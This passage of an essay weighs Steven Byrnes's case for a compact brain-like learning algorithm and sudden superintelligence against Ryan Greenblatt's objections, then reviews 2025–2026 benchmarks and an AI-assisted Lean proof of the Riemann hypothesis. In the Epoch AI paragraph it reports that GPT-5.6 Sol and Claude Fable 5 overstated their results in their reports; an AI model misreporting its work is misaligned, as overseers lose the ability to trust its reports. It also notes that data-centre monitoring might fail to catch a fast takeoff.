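If a short program for general intelligence exists, it may seem odd that nobody has found it, given how much money it would be worth. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but he gives some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that the proof might be elegant in hindsight and still take a lot of work to discover.

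Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². That is also a thousandth of the estimate for twenty years of a human brain, so his guess requires either the brain to do much less computation than the estimate assumes or the program to be much more efficient than a brain. He doesn't defend the figure in the post.

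His most striking estimate is that only "0–30 person-years" of research would separate the first impressive results from an AI that is much better than people in nearly every domain. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. Byrnes thinks this stage would last two years at most, and might even take place within a single training run. He gives three main reasons:

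- Language models become useful early because they imitate people. A system that has to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, would do nothing impressive until almost all of its design was right.
- Once it reached human level, there would be easy ways to go further, such as adding neurons, running it faster or letting copies share what they had learned.
- He can't think of an obstacle that would hold the system up for long between those two points. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

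Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't need the AI to improve itself for any of this to happen.

### Greenblatt's reply and other objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in a comment on Byrnes's post. He doesn't think a simple core would make progress quick. He says that much of the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, but that researchers needed many years to develop it.

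Greenblatt expects inefficient versions of any new method to come first. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and companies with large data centres would run it long before it worked on a gaming card. They could combine it with imitation of human text to make it useful sooner. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He argues that a person who hears a remark they don't understand asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to make the same remark in similar situations. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers only need some way to use the data, even if the brain uses it differently.

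He also disputes the lesson from AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from ordinary to champion level. He estimates from the training of AlphaGo Zero that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. A rich company might do this quickly, but it would be a serious obstacle for someone with one graphics card.

Another commenter argues that because natural selection works in small steps, each of the brain's innovations must have been useful when it appeared. If there were twenty of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre system, and then spend years on the rest. A third commenter replies that people also developed steam engines gradually, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This reply is fair, because researchers may discover the brain's parts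 in a different order from evolution, but it shows only that a sudden jump in ability is possible.

Some commenters doubt that the cortex uses an undiscovered method. One points out that several quite different network designs perform about as well as transformers, which could mean that most of the gains come from scale. Another, who has modelled the basal ganglia, thinks the cortex does roughly what transformers do, and that language models lack something like the brain's older regions.

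Byrnes makes a good case that a much better learning algorithm exists, since people learn from so little language. His case for 0–30 person-years is weaker, because it relies on his not being able to think of an obstacle. Greenblatt gives about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks. He gives about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there is a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

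How hard the program is to find affects how suddenly AI could advance. If only one or two insights are missing and the resulting program needs little computation, a small group could go from an obscure experiment to a system far beyond human ability before governments or other researchers noticed. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, so monitoring large data centres would do little good. If progress depends on many separate improvements, or on huge amounts of data and computation, people should have years to study and regulate weaker systems first. A short program doesn't guarantee a sudden advance, because it may still need a lot of computation to run.

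### Tests since 2025

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This counts against any version of Byrnes's view in which language models were close to their limit in 2025. It doesn't refute his prediction that they will never run a company alone, since a freelance project comes with a client and a clear task. It also makes his estimate of 0–30 person-years less striking. He starts counting when the new method can do impressive things that existing AI can't. As language models improve, the method has to be more capable before the count begins, so the remaining gap shrinks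 by definition.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' reports also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. This is moderate evidence that new learning methods are hard to find, even for systems that can carry out the experiments. It fits Byrnes's prediction that people, not language models, will discover the next approach, but models have been improving too quickly for one test to settle the matter.

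### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described a failed attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which did improve a bound on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

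The proof was about 17 million lines long. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this is seven times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting unused code, but this would have removed at most about 8 percent. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed every check. At 50 characters a line, the original would fill about 1,400 books and the rewrite about six, though both also rely on Mathlib.

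Nobody knows how long a version for human readers would be. Jay estimates that the short proof corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages. He based this on Alpöge's statement that the original came to 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that statement a joke. The real figure was 60,000, which would reduce Jay's estimate to about 300 pages. That is probably too low, since Rubinstein's unfinished guide already has 265 pages and leaves thirteen of the necessary claims unproved.

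The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a fairly simple outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate about sums over prime numbers and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the result. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres also notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI had obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each.

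Byrnes was therefore right that a problem can go unsolved for a very long time, despite a large prize and the efforts of many talented people, and then be solved. So far, the proof gives less support to his suggestion that the answer might be elegant, because it needed a great deal of accumulated mathematics. It also counts against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools like search engines, although Claude didn't work alone.

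The first proof was more than 200 times as long as one that followed within a week. Hutchison and colleagues also made their small genome by starting from a larger working one. If learning programs are similar, the first generally intelligent system may be far longer and less efficient than it needs to be, and people may find a short program only by studying and rewriting that system.
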